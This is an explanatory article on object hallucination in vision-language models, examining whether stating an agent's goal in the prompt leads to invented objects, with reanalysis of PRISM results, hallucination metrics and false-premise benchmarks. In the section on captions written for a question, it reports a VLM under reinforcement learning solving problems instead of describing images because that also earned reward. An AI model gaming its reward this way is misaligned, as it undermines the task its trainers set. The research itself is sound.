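# Does telling a vision-language model its goal make it hallucinate objects, and when do question-answer loops help?

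## What is a goal-conditioned description, and what counts as a hallucinated object?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can, for example, describe a photograph or answer a question about it. A well-known fault of VLMs is object hallucination, in which the text mentions an object that is not in the image. This is a nuisance in a photo caption, but it is worse when a machine acts on the text. An embodied agent, meaning a robot or simulated character that perceives a scene and acts in it to carry out a task, may rely on a VLM to describe its camera images. If the description includes a microwave that is not there, the agent may try to use it.

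The usual VLM, as Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe it, has an encoder that turns the image into numerical vectors, a large language model, and a network that aligns the two. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, then train them together on images with captions, and finally on instructions and questions about images. The finished model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, write the rule as

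$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the text of the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the tokens already written. Image and prompt both condition every word. If the user puts a goal into $x$, the goal can shift the probability of each object name in the description, and nothing in the formula reserves the naming of objects for the image.

### Three ways to describe the same kitchen

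An agent can use a VLM to describe the current camera image at each step and a separate language model to choose the next action. The language model is the policy, meaning the part that chooses actions. It reads the VLM's description, the goal and the recent history, but it never receives the image.

*PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of producing those words. The example throughout is one of its household tasks, "heat some egg and put it on the dining table".

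In the simplest arrangement, the VLM receives the image and the instruction "Describe the scene in detail". The resulting description is goal-free because the prompt is the same whatever the task. For the egg task, the VLM listed a table with plants, bottles, bowls and "other things" on it, and a wall behind.

That description may be entirely true, but it is of little use to the policy because it mentions neither an egg nor anything to heat one with. The "other things" may include the egg, but the policy can't determine whether they do. People supply the goal because a short description can cover only some of the dozens of objects in a kitchen, and without the goal the model has no basis for choosing the egg over the plants.

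The obvious way to give a VLM the goal is to write it into the prompt, which produces a goal-conditioned description. The prompt in *PRISM* tells the model that it is a robot, states the goal, and continues, "Identify the key elements to reach the goal. Then, describe the image." This adds one line of text and no extra calls to the model. Knowing the goal may help the model pick out the egg behind the bowl, but it may also lead the model to report a microwave that isn't there, because heating an egg calls for one. The prompt also asks for the key elements before the description, and a model could name those from the goal alone, without using the image. Any difference in the output is therefore an effect of the whole prompt, not necessarily of the goal alone.

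Some agents have no goal-free stage. In the agent design that *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to test VLMs, a single model receives the instruction and the image, writes a description, and then reasons and plans. The description is always goal-conditioned because the instruction is already in the model's input.

The remaining arrangement starts from the goal-free description and adds a question-answer loop. The language model, which has the goal, asks the VLM about whatever seems to be missing and uses the answers to revise the description. For the egg task, it asked whether the VLM saw an egg, a stove or other heating source, a plate or container for the cooked egg, and a dining table. The VLM is never told the goal, but each question names an object the goal involves.

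### Omission and hallucination

A description can fail the policy by omitting an object that is in the image and matters for the task, or by hallucinating an object. The standard definition of object hallucination is coarse. Li and colleagues exclude errors about the number, attributes or position of real objects, so calling a brown egg white does not count. The definition also refers to the image, not the room, so if there is a microwave behind the camera, mentioning it in the description is still a hallucination.

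Some papers count omissions as hallucinations. Si and colleagues use the terms "omission hallucination" and "fabrication hallucination", and *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for visual agents, groups both under "detection hallucination". It is better to keep "omission" and "hallucination" separate, because reducing one error can increase the other. For example, an empty description contains no hallucinations but omits every object, and listing everything ever found in any kitchen avoids omissions by including objects that aren't in the image.

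Si and colleagues found the trade-off when they tested visual contrastive decoding, a remedy that compares the model's output for an image with its output for a distorted copy to weaken the influence of learned language patterns. On the VLM LLaVA-1.5, it reduced omissions but markedly increased the number of absent objects that the model accepted as present. They also propose a method that, in their tests, reduces omissions without this increase, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

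Whether it is worse to invent an object or omit one depends on who uses the description. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out that a caption is a summary, not expected to be complete, and that human judges care more about correctness than detail. Omissions matter more when an agent's policy relies on the description, because leaving out an egg the agent needs can stop the task just as inventing a microwave can.

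### Errors of perception and errors of planning

*ERA* (2025), a paper on training VLMs as agents, defines perception errors as incorrect descriptions of the current state and planning errors as mistakes in planning future steps. Suppose an agent plans to open a microwave when there is none. This is a planning error if the agent described the scene correctly, but a perception error if it described a microwave, because the plan then followed reasonably from a false description.

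*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports planning errors of this sort in language models that receive a task and a written list of the objects in the scene. In its opening example, a robot is told to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. The planner may still include one in the plan, and the robot may then press buttons on a bare wall. The scene description is correct here, so the error does not come from perception.

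To tell the two errors apart, one has to check the description against the image and then the plan against the description. Success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes its task, cannot distinguish them because both lower it. A camera image shows only part of a home, so a plan to *look for* a microwave that isn't in view may be sensible. The plan is at fault only if it assumes the microwave is there.

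### CHAIR and POPE

The older of the two standard measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in a per-object and a per-caption form:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The researchers used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human captions and outlines of 80 kinds of objects. A program matches the words in a generated caption, including synonyms, to the 80 object names and checks each name against a list of objects known to be in the image. The researchers built that list from both the outlines and the human captions, because either source alone missed real objects and made the hallucination count too high.

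An imaginary photograph for the egg task shows a dining table, a bowl, a bottle, a plant and an egg. A goal-conditioned description mentions the table, the bowl, the egg and a microwave. The microwave is not in the photograph, so one of the four mentioned objects is hallucinated and CHAIR$_i$ is 1/4. A goal-free description mentions the table, the plant, the bottle and the bowl, which are all in the photograph, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 0. CHAIR$_s$ for the pair is 1/2 because one of the two descriptions contains a hallucinated object.

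By this measure the goal-free description is perfect, although it leaves out the egg. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) guards against this by also reporting recall, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. But recall is 3/5 for the description with the egg and 4/5 for the one without, because a plant counts as much as an egg. Neither measure shows whether a description omits an object the agent needs.

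CHAIR also depends on how much the model writes. Adding six real objects to the goal-conditioned description lowers CHAIR$_i$ from 1/4 to 1/10, even though the hallucinated microwave is still there. Chakraborty and colleagues object that, of two outputs with equally many hallucinations, the shorter gets the worse score. CHAIR$_s$ instead rises with length, because a longer caption has more chances to include a false object. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being false, the share of captions with an error would be $1 - 0.95^n$ for $n$ mentions, which is 19% for four mentions and 46% for twelve.

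Real captions can score worse on both CHAIR$_s$ and CHAIR$_i$ as they get longer. Li and colleagues gave five VLMs two instructions with nearly the same meaning, to generate "a short caption" and to provide "a brief description". For mPLUG-Owl, the second instruction produced captions almost three times as long. CHAIR$_s$ rose from 25.4% to 76.8%, and CHAIR$_i$ from 14.8% to 30.2%. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but the models of 2018 wrote single sentences of about nine words. CHAIR comparisons of goal-free and goal-conditioned descriptions should therefore control for length.

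Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problem. It drops free description and asks the VLM yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present and half about absent ones. With $TP$ for "yes" to a present object, $FP$ for "yes" to an absent one and $FN$ for "no" to a present one, the scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

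along with plain accuracy. Ask six questions about the egg photograph: table, bowl and egg, which are there, and microwave, chair and surfboard, which are not. A model that says "yes" to everything except the surfboard has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. That looks respectable for a model that accepted two absent objects out of three. A model that always says "yes" still gets 0.67, and one of the five VLMs, MultiModal-GPT, came out at almost exactly that. Hence Li and colleagues also report how often each model answers "yes".

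The difficulty of the questions depends on how the absent objects are chosen. POPE picks them at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The adversarial questions test the model's co-occurrence prior, its learned expectation that certain objects appear together. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of questions correctly with random absent objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. An agent's task tends to produce the adversarial case, because the objects needed to heat an egg are ones that kitchens usually have.

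Li and colleagues checked whether answers to such questions match what a model writes unprompted. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, and 5 appeared. So a "no" is good evidence that the model will not mention the object. The check does not show whether a "yes" means that the model would mention it. When asked, a model may say that an image contains a microwave it would never have brought up. This matters for question-answer loops because their questions have the same form as POPE's.

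One variant can confuse readers. Chakraborty and colleagues use the name POPE for the share of questions about absent objects that get a wrong "yes", and they ask whether a planner's text mentions the object:

$$P_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{questions about absent objects}}$$

A higher score is worse here, unlike the F1 score in the original. Both measures are still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) relies on CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) relies on POPE.

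### Similarity to a reference text

Many papers, *PRISM* among them, also score a description by its resemblance to a reference text. ROUGE-L, from the *ROUGE* (2004) package for judging summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie (2005), matches single words, and accepts word stems and synonyms. BERTScore, by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), represents each token as a vector that reflects its context, pairs it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a candidate text with token vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a reference text with token vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the precision is

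$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{1 \le i \le n} \cos(c_j, r_i)$$

None of these formulas includes the image or a term for objects, so a false object name is just one poorly matching word among many. Suppose the reference is "a bowl and an egg on the table". The false caption "a bowl and a microwave on the table" shares six of its eight words with the reference in order, so its ROUGE-L is 0.75. The true caption "The table holds one egg beside a bowl" shares only two of its eight words in order and scores 0.25.

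Rohrbach and colleagues show the same thing with a real photograph of a woman on the phone. One model hallucinated a bench, and its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, another similarity metric, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54. The correct caption scored slightly higher on METEOR, 0.26 to 0.23, but across three captioning models, the correlation between METEOR scores and the absence of hallucinations was only 0.17 to 0.24.

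In simulated homes, the reference text can list objects that the image doesn't show. Aissi and colleagues take their reference text from the simulator's written record of the scene. One record they print lists a spray bottle, toilet paper, a plunger and a cloth. In the matching image, only the spray bottle is directly visible. The toilet paper is behind it, and the plunger and cloth are not in the picture. A description scored against that record would gain points for inventing a plunger.

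## Does giving the model its goal make its scene descriptions less accurate?

Giving the model its goal may make its descriptions less accurate, but there is little evidence for this. In *PRISM*, an agent in simulated homes completed 69% of its tasks when the VLM described each scene without the goal, and 64% when the prompt included it. Aissi and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinated objects, but they did not count how many there were. Their measures of description quality gave conflicting results, and other researchers have often found that captions written with a question in mind are more useful than generic ones.

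### The test in simulated homes

The homes come from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a test environment that combines two older ones. One draws household rooms as images, and the other is a text game that describes the same rooms in words. The agent acts in the 120 rooms through short text commands, such as going to a cabinet or taking an object.

Every task starts with the agent searching for a particular object, often by opening drawers and cabinets. In one of the six task types, the agent then puts the object somewhere. In three others, it washes, heats or cools the object before placing it. The remaining two types are finding and placing two objects ("Pick2") and examining an object under a lamp ("Look").

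Aissi and colleagues used the 134 test tasks, all set in rooms that do not occur in the training tasks. Idefics2-8B, a VLM they did not train further, wrote the descriptions. The policy was Qwen3 4B, a language model they had fine-tuned to imitate the successful runs of a rule-based program. Its input included the last five steps and their descriptions, so an invented object could remain in the input for several steps after the camera had moved on.

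The success rates below are from *PRISM*, and the numbers of episodes are from ALFWorld. The last column converts the percentages into episodes.

| Task type | Episodes | Goal-free | Goal-conditioned | Change in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 24 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Look | 18 | 77% | 67% | −2 |
| Clean | 31 | 71% | 74% | +1 |
| Heat | 23 | 74% | 69% | −1 |
| Cool | 21 | 62% | 48% | −3 |
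| Pick2 | 17 | 53% | 50% | 0 or −1 |
| Average | 134 in all | 69% | 64% | −5 or −6 in all |

In their text, Aissi and colleagues give slightly different figures, 68% for the goal-free agent and a loss of 4 points with the goal. They probably dropped the decimals, since the plain average of the six task types is 68.7% without the goal and 63.8% with it, a gap of 4.8 points.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

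A five-point difference over 134 episodes is about seven episodes. That slightly overstates the effect, because the plain average gives Pick2, with 17 episodes, as much weight as Clean, with 31. By direct count, the agent succeeded in five or six fewer episodes with the goal than without it.

If the two sets of episodes were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{134} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{134}} \approx 0.058$$

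or 5.8 points, which is more than the drop itself. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 6.

This calculation ignores the fact that both agents faced the same 134 tasks. A paired comparison, which looks only at tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed, can detect smaller differences. Aissi and colleagues do not report results task by task, but the table sets a limit on what a paired test could find. In the case most favourable to their claim, the goal cost the agent seven tasks (two in Look, one in Heat, three in Cool, one in Pick2) and won it one in Clean. If the goal made no difference, each of those eight tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would occur with probability

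$$2 \times \frac{1 + 8}{2^8} \approx 0.07$$

That just misses the usual 5% threshold. Any further tasks on which the two agents traded places would weaken the result. (The reconstruction is approximate: 50% of 17 is not a whole number of episodes, so some of the percentages may be averages over several runs.)

The results for individual task types are even less reliable. Cool fell the most, from 62% to 48%, or from 13 of 21 episodes to 10. Look fell from 77% to 67%. Another of the paper's comparisons, which used goal-free descriptions throughout, had the same drop in Look, from 77% with Qwen3 as the policy to 67% with Mistral-7B. Heat moved the other way, from 74% to 82%. Changing the policy cannot make the VLM hallucinate, so Look can fall this much without any increase in hallucination.

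So the success rates don't show whether giving the model its goal does harm, since they are consistent with both no loss and a real loss of ten points.

Aissi and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the policy on goal-conditioned descriptions before testing it with them. A policy trained on one style of description may do worse with another, even if both are equally accurate.

### Were the descriptions themselves worse?

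Aissi and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the text that ALFWorld generates for the same scenes. They used ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, and they had a language model, GPT-5, choose which of three descriptions was closest to the reference text. The third candidate was the output of their question-answer loop, which won most often. They did this for Idefics2 and for a second VLM, InternVL. The preprint by Aissi and colleagues gives these values:

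| Measure | Idefics2, goal-free | Idefics2, goal-conditioned | InternVL, goal-free | InternVL, goal-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| METEOR | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.198 |
| BERTScore | 0.565 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| Chosen by the judge | 25.9% | 27.5% | 3.6% | 29.5% |

With Idefics2, adding the goal lowered the three similarity scores by 0.02 or less, but the judge chose the goal-conditioned description slightly more often. With InternVL, ROUGE-L fell but the other measures all improved, and the judge chose the goal-conditioned description eight times as often.

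The goal seems to have made InternVL's descriptions more like the reference text, since BERTScore rose by 0.083 and ROUGE-L fell by only 0.016. Aissi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the goal reduces description quality with InternVL too. They call the BERTScore improvement marginal and emphasize the fall in ROUGE-L. But they describe a smaller BERTScore rise of 0.068 as substantial when their loop achieved it with Idefics2.

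Aissi and colleagues report no significance test between goal-free and goal-conditioned descriptions, which is the comparison that matters for the claim about goals. Each chart compares three kinds of description and marks two comparisons with significance stars, but the accompanying text links the threshold, p < 0.005, to the loop's lead over the other two kinds.

Another problem with the judge's percentages is that they are shares of a three-way vote. The loop starts from the goal-free description and adds to it, so when the goal-free description is better than the goal-conditioned one, the loop's version may be better still and win the vote. InternVL's 3.6% may therefore understate how well its goal-free descriptions would do against the goal-conditioned ones in a two-way vote.

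### The CD on the table

The direct evidence of hallucination is a single example, in which the goal was to put a CD on the dining table. Without the goal, the VLM described a table with cups, a laptop, a candle and "other things", and some frames in the background. With the goal, it described cups, a laptop and a "cd on the table". Aissi and colleagues report that the scene contained no CD, and that the VLM answered that none was visible when asked about CDs in the question-answer loop.

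This is the error one would worry about, because the invented object is the one named in the goal, and even the wording resembles the instruction. An agent relying on the description would try to pick up a CD that wasn't there.

But the paper includes two more goal-conditioned descriptions from ALFWorld, and in neither does the VLM invent anything from the goal. In one, the agent had to put a pen in a drawer. The VLM listed books, CDs, a clock and "other items", but left out a black pen that it later reported when asked about it during the question-answer loop. In the other, the agent had to put a cellphone on an armchair. The VLM mentioned a chair, a table, a frame and a light, but didn't report a phone until asked. We can't estimate a rate from three examples chosen by the researchers, but in this set the goal-conditioned prompt led to more omissions than hallucinations.

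Aissi and colleagues observe that in several instances, descriptions written with the goal were almost identical to those written without it. They suggest that the lower success rate could come from hallucination, or from the goal leading the VLM to write descriptions unlike those it learned to write in training. The second problem could make descriptions vaguer or less complete without adding false objects, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

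### Why the scores cannot settle it

Aissi and colleagues could have told them apart by counting the objects that the VLM described but the picture didn't show, but they do not report such a count. Their scores are a poor substitute because they compare the descriptions with the simulator's record, which can include objects outside the picture, so a VLM can score higher by guessing at those objects.

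The record also leaves out much of what is visible. The one with the plunger lists four things on a toilet but no wall or floor. A VLM told to describe a scene in detail will mention walls, curtains and lamps, which makes its text less like the record. If it is told to look for something instead, it may mention mainly small objects on surfaces, as the record does. That might explain InternVL's improvement even if its descriptions were no more accurate.

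The judge's instructions also favour naming the reference's objects over avoiding hallucinated ones. They tell GPT-5 to focus on "the presence of all objects mentioned in the GT" (the ground truth, or reference text) and, more generally, to compare each detail, but they don't tell it to penalise objects that the reference lacks. Suppose the reference lists a bowl, an egg and a plate, and the plate is out of view. One description mentions the bowl and the egg. Another mentions both but also guesses that there is a plate and a kettle. A judge following the instructions would have good reason to choose the second, although half of its objects are hallucinated.

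Besides stating the goal, the goal-conditioned prompt asks for key elements and drops the words "in detail". Li and colleagues' captioning experiment showed that even a small change of wording can matter, so either difference could have affected the results. A cleaner test would use the same wording in both conditions and add only the goal to one of them.

Asking for key elements would complicate even a proper count of hallucinated objects. A VLM's response might list a microwave as a requirement for heating an egg, then describe a kitchen without one. The response mentions an absent object but doesn't describe it as present. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) sorts such mentions into types, including objects named as part of a purpose ("a cup for holding" something), objects that someone is looking or waiting for, and objects described as only possible. A program that matches words to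 a list of objects, as CHAIR does, would count the microwave as hallucinated. A count of absent objects in goal-conditioned descriptions therefore has to separate objects listed as requirements from objects described as present. Otherwise, the goal will appear to cause hallucinations because the prompt asked for a list of requirements.

### Captions written for a question

Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures, gives some reason to expect the opposite result. *PromptCap* (Hu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) used a method that resembles the agent's pipeline, in which a captioning model describes the picture and a language model, GPT-3, answers from the caption without receiving the picture. The captioning model was given the question, for example "what type plane is this?", so that it could describe the relevant details. On three sets of questions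 about images, GPT-3 was more accurate with these captions than with captions from the generic model on which PromptCap was built. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 60.4% on OK-VQA, from 51.0% to 56.3% on A-OKVQA and from 64.9% to 74.1% on VQAv2.

However, Hu and colleagues trained their captioning model as well as changing its prompt. They first had GPT-3 rewrite human captions so that each would help answer a question with a known answer. They then trained the model on the rewrites from which GPT-3 could produce the right answer, so it learned from thousands of cases in which the relevant detail was in the picture. Even so, most of the failures they describe come from captions that lacked the useful information or contained false information.

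Training seems to matter a great deal. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel to *PRISM*, using math and science problems instead of household tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described each image, and a text-only language model solved the problem from the description. Without further training, generic captions led to more correct answers than captions written for the question, on average over seven benchmarks. Gou and colleagues suggest that this is because VLMs get much more practice in ordinary captioning than in captioning for a question. Aissi and colleagues' second explanation is essentially the same.

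Gou and colleagues then trained the VLM by reinforcement learning. The VLM wrote several captions for each problem, a language model tried to solve the problem from each caption, and captions that led to correct answers earned a reward. This training reversed the order, with the question-guided version averaging 53.2% and the generic version 51.1%. In both versions, the VLM also supplied a tentative solution. If the same holds for agents, the loss in *PRISM* may come from using a VLM without this training rather than from giving it a goal.

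During training, the VLM began to solve the problems instead of describing the images, because a solution also earned the reward. Gou and colleagues had to add a penalty for leaving out the caption. This is relevant to the "key elements" prompt because a prompt that contains a task gives a model something to do other than describe.

Without special training, giving the captioning model the question has a small and unreliable benefit. Kao, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *QG-CoC*, compared captions written with and without the question on problems that mostly involve several images. Adding the question raised answer accuracy by 0.4 to 2.0 points for three models on two benchmarks, averaged over captions of different lengths and scopes. In a larger comparison of detailed captions, covering five models and five benchmarks, the question-guided captions did better in 15 of the 25 pairings and worse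 in 10. On the MMMU benchmark, they raised accuracy by 5.7 points with Gemini-1.5-Flash and lowered it by 4.3 with GPT-4o. The answering model also received the images in these tests, so, unlike the policy in *PRISM*, it could check the captions against them.

These results all measure whether the answer was right, not whether the caption was true. A caption can include the bus colour needed to answer a question and still invent a bench. Two studies of image descriptions for blind and low-vision people come closer to measuring truth. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions* (2025), the model received questions that earlier users had asked, as a hint about what people want to know. Of 92 descriptions, 70 were accurate with this context and 58 without it. The difference of 13 points is just under two standard errors by the same unpaired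 calculation as above. Errors remained in both conditions. For a thermostat at 75 degrees, the model reported 77 with the context and 73 without it.

*Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) used the text of the surrounding web page as context and found a similar share of accurate sentences with and without it. The context could still lead to unsupported statements. For a photograph of the singer Billie Eilish holding awards, posted with a text about a change of brand, the description said that the gleam of the awards symbolised "a brand transformation". That idea came from the post rather than the picture, much as the CD came from the instruction. However, the model also made unsupported statements about images when it had no context.

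None of these results compares how often models describe objects that aren't in the scene with and without a goal. They all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### The cost of leaving the goal out

Descriptions written without a goal can also lead to errors. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GEASS*, had VLMs describe images in detail and found that the descriptions left out smaller objects more often. They then gave each model its own description along with the image and asked about objects that cover less than 5% of the picture. With the description, each model gave wrong answers to between 14% and 21% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

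Accuracy on these small-object questions rose by 5 to 7 points when the caption mentioned the object in question and fell by 10 to 14.5 points when it did not, even though the models could still see the image. A policy that reads only the description cannot check the image, so it may be more easily misled when the description omits small objects such as eggs, pens and CDs.

### Whether the object is in view

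How often the named object is present may explain much of the conflict between *PRISM* and the work on question answering. Someone who asks what type of plane this is has usually seen a plane in the picture, so a captioning model biased towards the words of the question will usually describe something that is there. But an agent's goal stays the same at every step, and while the agent is searching for an egg, most of its camera images don't contain one.

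The goal's effect on accuracy depends on how often the object is in view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding the goal raises the chance that a VLM mentions an egg from 50% to 90% when an egg is in view, and from 1% to 10% when it isn't. If 90 of 100 images contain an egg, true reports rise from 45 to 81 and false ones from about 0 to 1, so the goal clearly helps. If only 10 of the 100 contain an egg, true reports rise from 5 to 9 but false ones rise from about 1 to 9, so half of the VLM's reports of an egg are now false.

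Aissi and colleagues report one success rate and one set of description scores over all images, without separating images that show the object from those that don't. If giving the model its goal helped in some images and hurt in others, the effects could largely cancel out in these averages and leave a difference of a few episodes.

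## Which features of a prompt make a model report an absent object?

A goal such as "heat some egg and put it on the dining table" can affect a description in several ways. It names an egg, which is a plausible object in a kitchen. It may also imply that an egg is in view. And it gives the model a task, which may favour a useful answer over "I don't see one". Researchers have varied all of these features, though mostly in questions about photographs rather than in descriptions for an agent. In their tests, naming an unlikely object causes few errors. Errors are more common when the object is plausible, and usually more common still when the question is worded as if the object is present.

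A question of that last kind has a false premise because it assumes something untrue of the image, as "What colour is the chair?" does when there is no chair. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that this differs from asking "Is there a chair?", because the model has to notice that the chair is missing without being asked whether it is there.

A goal does not contain a false premise of this kind. "Heat some egg" implies at most that there is an egg somewhere in the home, and the goal is still sensible when an agent has just started searching and has no egg in view. False-premise tests are therefore only indirect evidence about goals. A goal may have a weaker effect because it makes no claim about the image. But a request for a description, unlike a yes-or-no question, doesn't prompt the model to check for the egg. None of the tests below gives the model a goal before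 asking it to describe a scene.

### Plausible objects and presupposed ones

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark designed to separate the effects of plausibility and presupposition. It uses varied photographs from MSCOCO, each assigned three objects: one present, one absent but plausible, and one absent and chosen at random.

To find the plausible object, they measured how strongly pairs of objects go together across the whole collection. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often objects $a$ and $b$ share an image with how often they would do so by chance:

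$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose a collection of 1,000 images has stoves in 100, microwaves in 50 and both in 30. By chance, only 5 images would have both, so the PMI is log 6, or about 1.8. If plants appear in 200 images and share 10 of them with microwaves, as expected by chance, the PMI is 0. An absent object's score for a photograph is the sum of its positive PMI values with everything in the picture, so a stove raises the microwave's score and a plant does not. PMI corrects for how common each object is, whereas a plain count of shared images would favour common objects.

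The researchers then went down the ranking until they found an absent object. They checked each candidate with an object detector and used a VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, for uncertain cases. One photograph shows a baseball game, with a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person. "Baseball player" ranked highest, followed by "baseball cap", which was the highest-ranked object that the check found to be absent. The random object was a statue.

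Each photograph comes with four questions. Three ask whether the image contains the bat, the statue and the cap, and tell the model to answer only yes or no. The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", and the model passes if it doesn't go along with the idea that there is a cap. These are the percentages of correct answers on 3,000 photographs, with objects taken from MSCOCO's own labels:

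| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presence presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL wrongly accepted 3% of the random objects and 19% of the plausible ones, and it accepted the presupposition 35% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, the weakest of the five, accepted the presupposition 94% of the time. InternVL3.5 recognised present objects better than any other model in the table but accepted more than a third of the plausible absent ones. Plausibility lowered InternVL3.5's score more than the presupposition did (29 points against 23), while the presupposition had the larger effect on Qwen2-VL (28 points against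 11).

Of the four questions, the one about a plausible absent object is probably the most like a stated goal, because it names the object without claiming that it is there. The five models got between 13% and 45% of these questions wrong. The results for presupposed objects matter more for question-answer loops, because a language model can easily ask what is on a plate before establishing that there is a plate.

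Khayatan and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from the prompt and from learned expectations rather than from poor vision, because the models do well on present and random objects. But a random object such as a statue is easy to rule out. Ruling out a cap on a batter's head takes a closer look, particularly if the batter is wearing a helmet, so some of the errors on plausible objects may be failures of vision.

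Unlike the others, the presupposing question is also open-ended, so the model has to volunteer the correction. The scoring may even be lenient. According to the printed instructions, the judge, GPT-5 mini, receives the model's answer and the object's name but not the question, and it counts the object as claimed only if the answer mentions or clearly implies it. "A red letter B" might then pass as a correct response to the question about the logo. Qwen2-VL's lead on plausible objects calls for some caution, because Qwen2-VL helped decide which objects were absent.

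In *Describe, Don't Ask*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) attribute models' acceptance of such premises to the questions used in training. Some methods for teaching VLMs to recognise fine detail use questions written about a particular region of an image, so the object in the question always exists and the model never needs to say that it doesn't. They train instead on general requests for descriptions, which name no object. They report that the resulting model is less easily misled by questions about absent objects, but support this with only a handful of examples.

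### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues tried to train the error away. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$, here an image and a question, with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, w \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

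where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that it gave before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The quantity falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The weight $w$, which is the researchers' addition, is larger for pairs with a clear contrast, such as one answer that denies there are high heels in the picture and another that describes them.

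The model wrote most of its own training answers. The researchers gave it synthetic images with a hint about which objects were present, using a true hint to get the better answer of a pair and a false hint to get the worse one. The 20,000 pairs included questions about absent objects, questions with true premises, and requests for descriptions.

On HalluScope's presupposing questions, LLaVA-1.5's average score across the two sets of photographs improved from 5.9% to 84.7%, and Qwen2-VL's improved from 58.0% to 82.8%. Visual contrastive decoding, the remedy that uses a distorted copy of the image, raised the averages to only 7.7% and 58.4%.

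The training also made the models report present objects as absent more often. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. The drop was larger on CP-Bench, where every question presupposes an object and the object is present in half of them. Qwen2-VL's rejection rate for false premises rose from 19.2% to 75.0%, but its acceptance rate for true premises fell from 88.0% to 69.6%.

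Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the object is in view. Qwen2-VL gained 55.8 points on absent objects and lost 18.4 on present ones. If a share $p$ of the questions concern present objects, the training helps overall when

$$(1-p) \times 55.8 > p \times 18.4$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 0.75. An agent searching for an egg is well below that, since most of its images contain no egg, but it would also overlook more of the eggs it came across.

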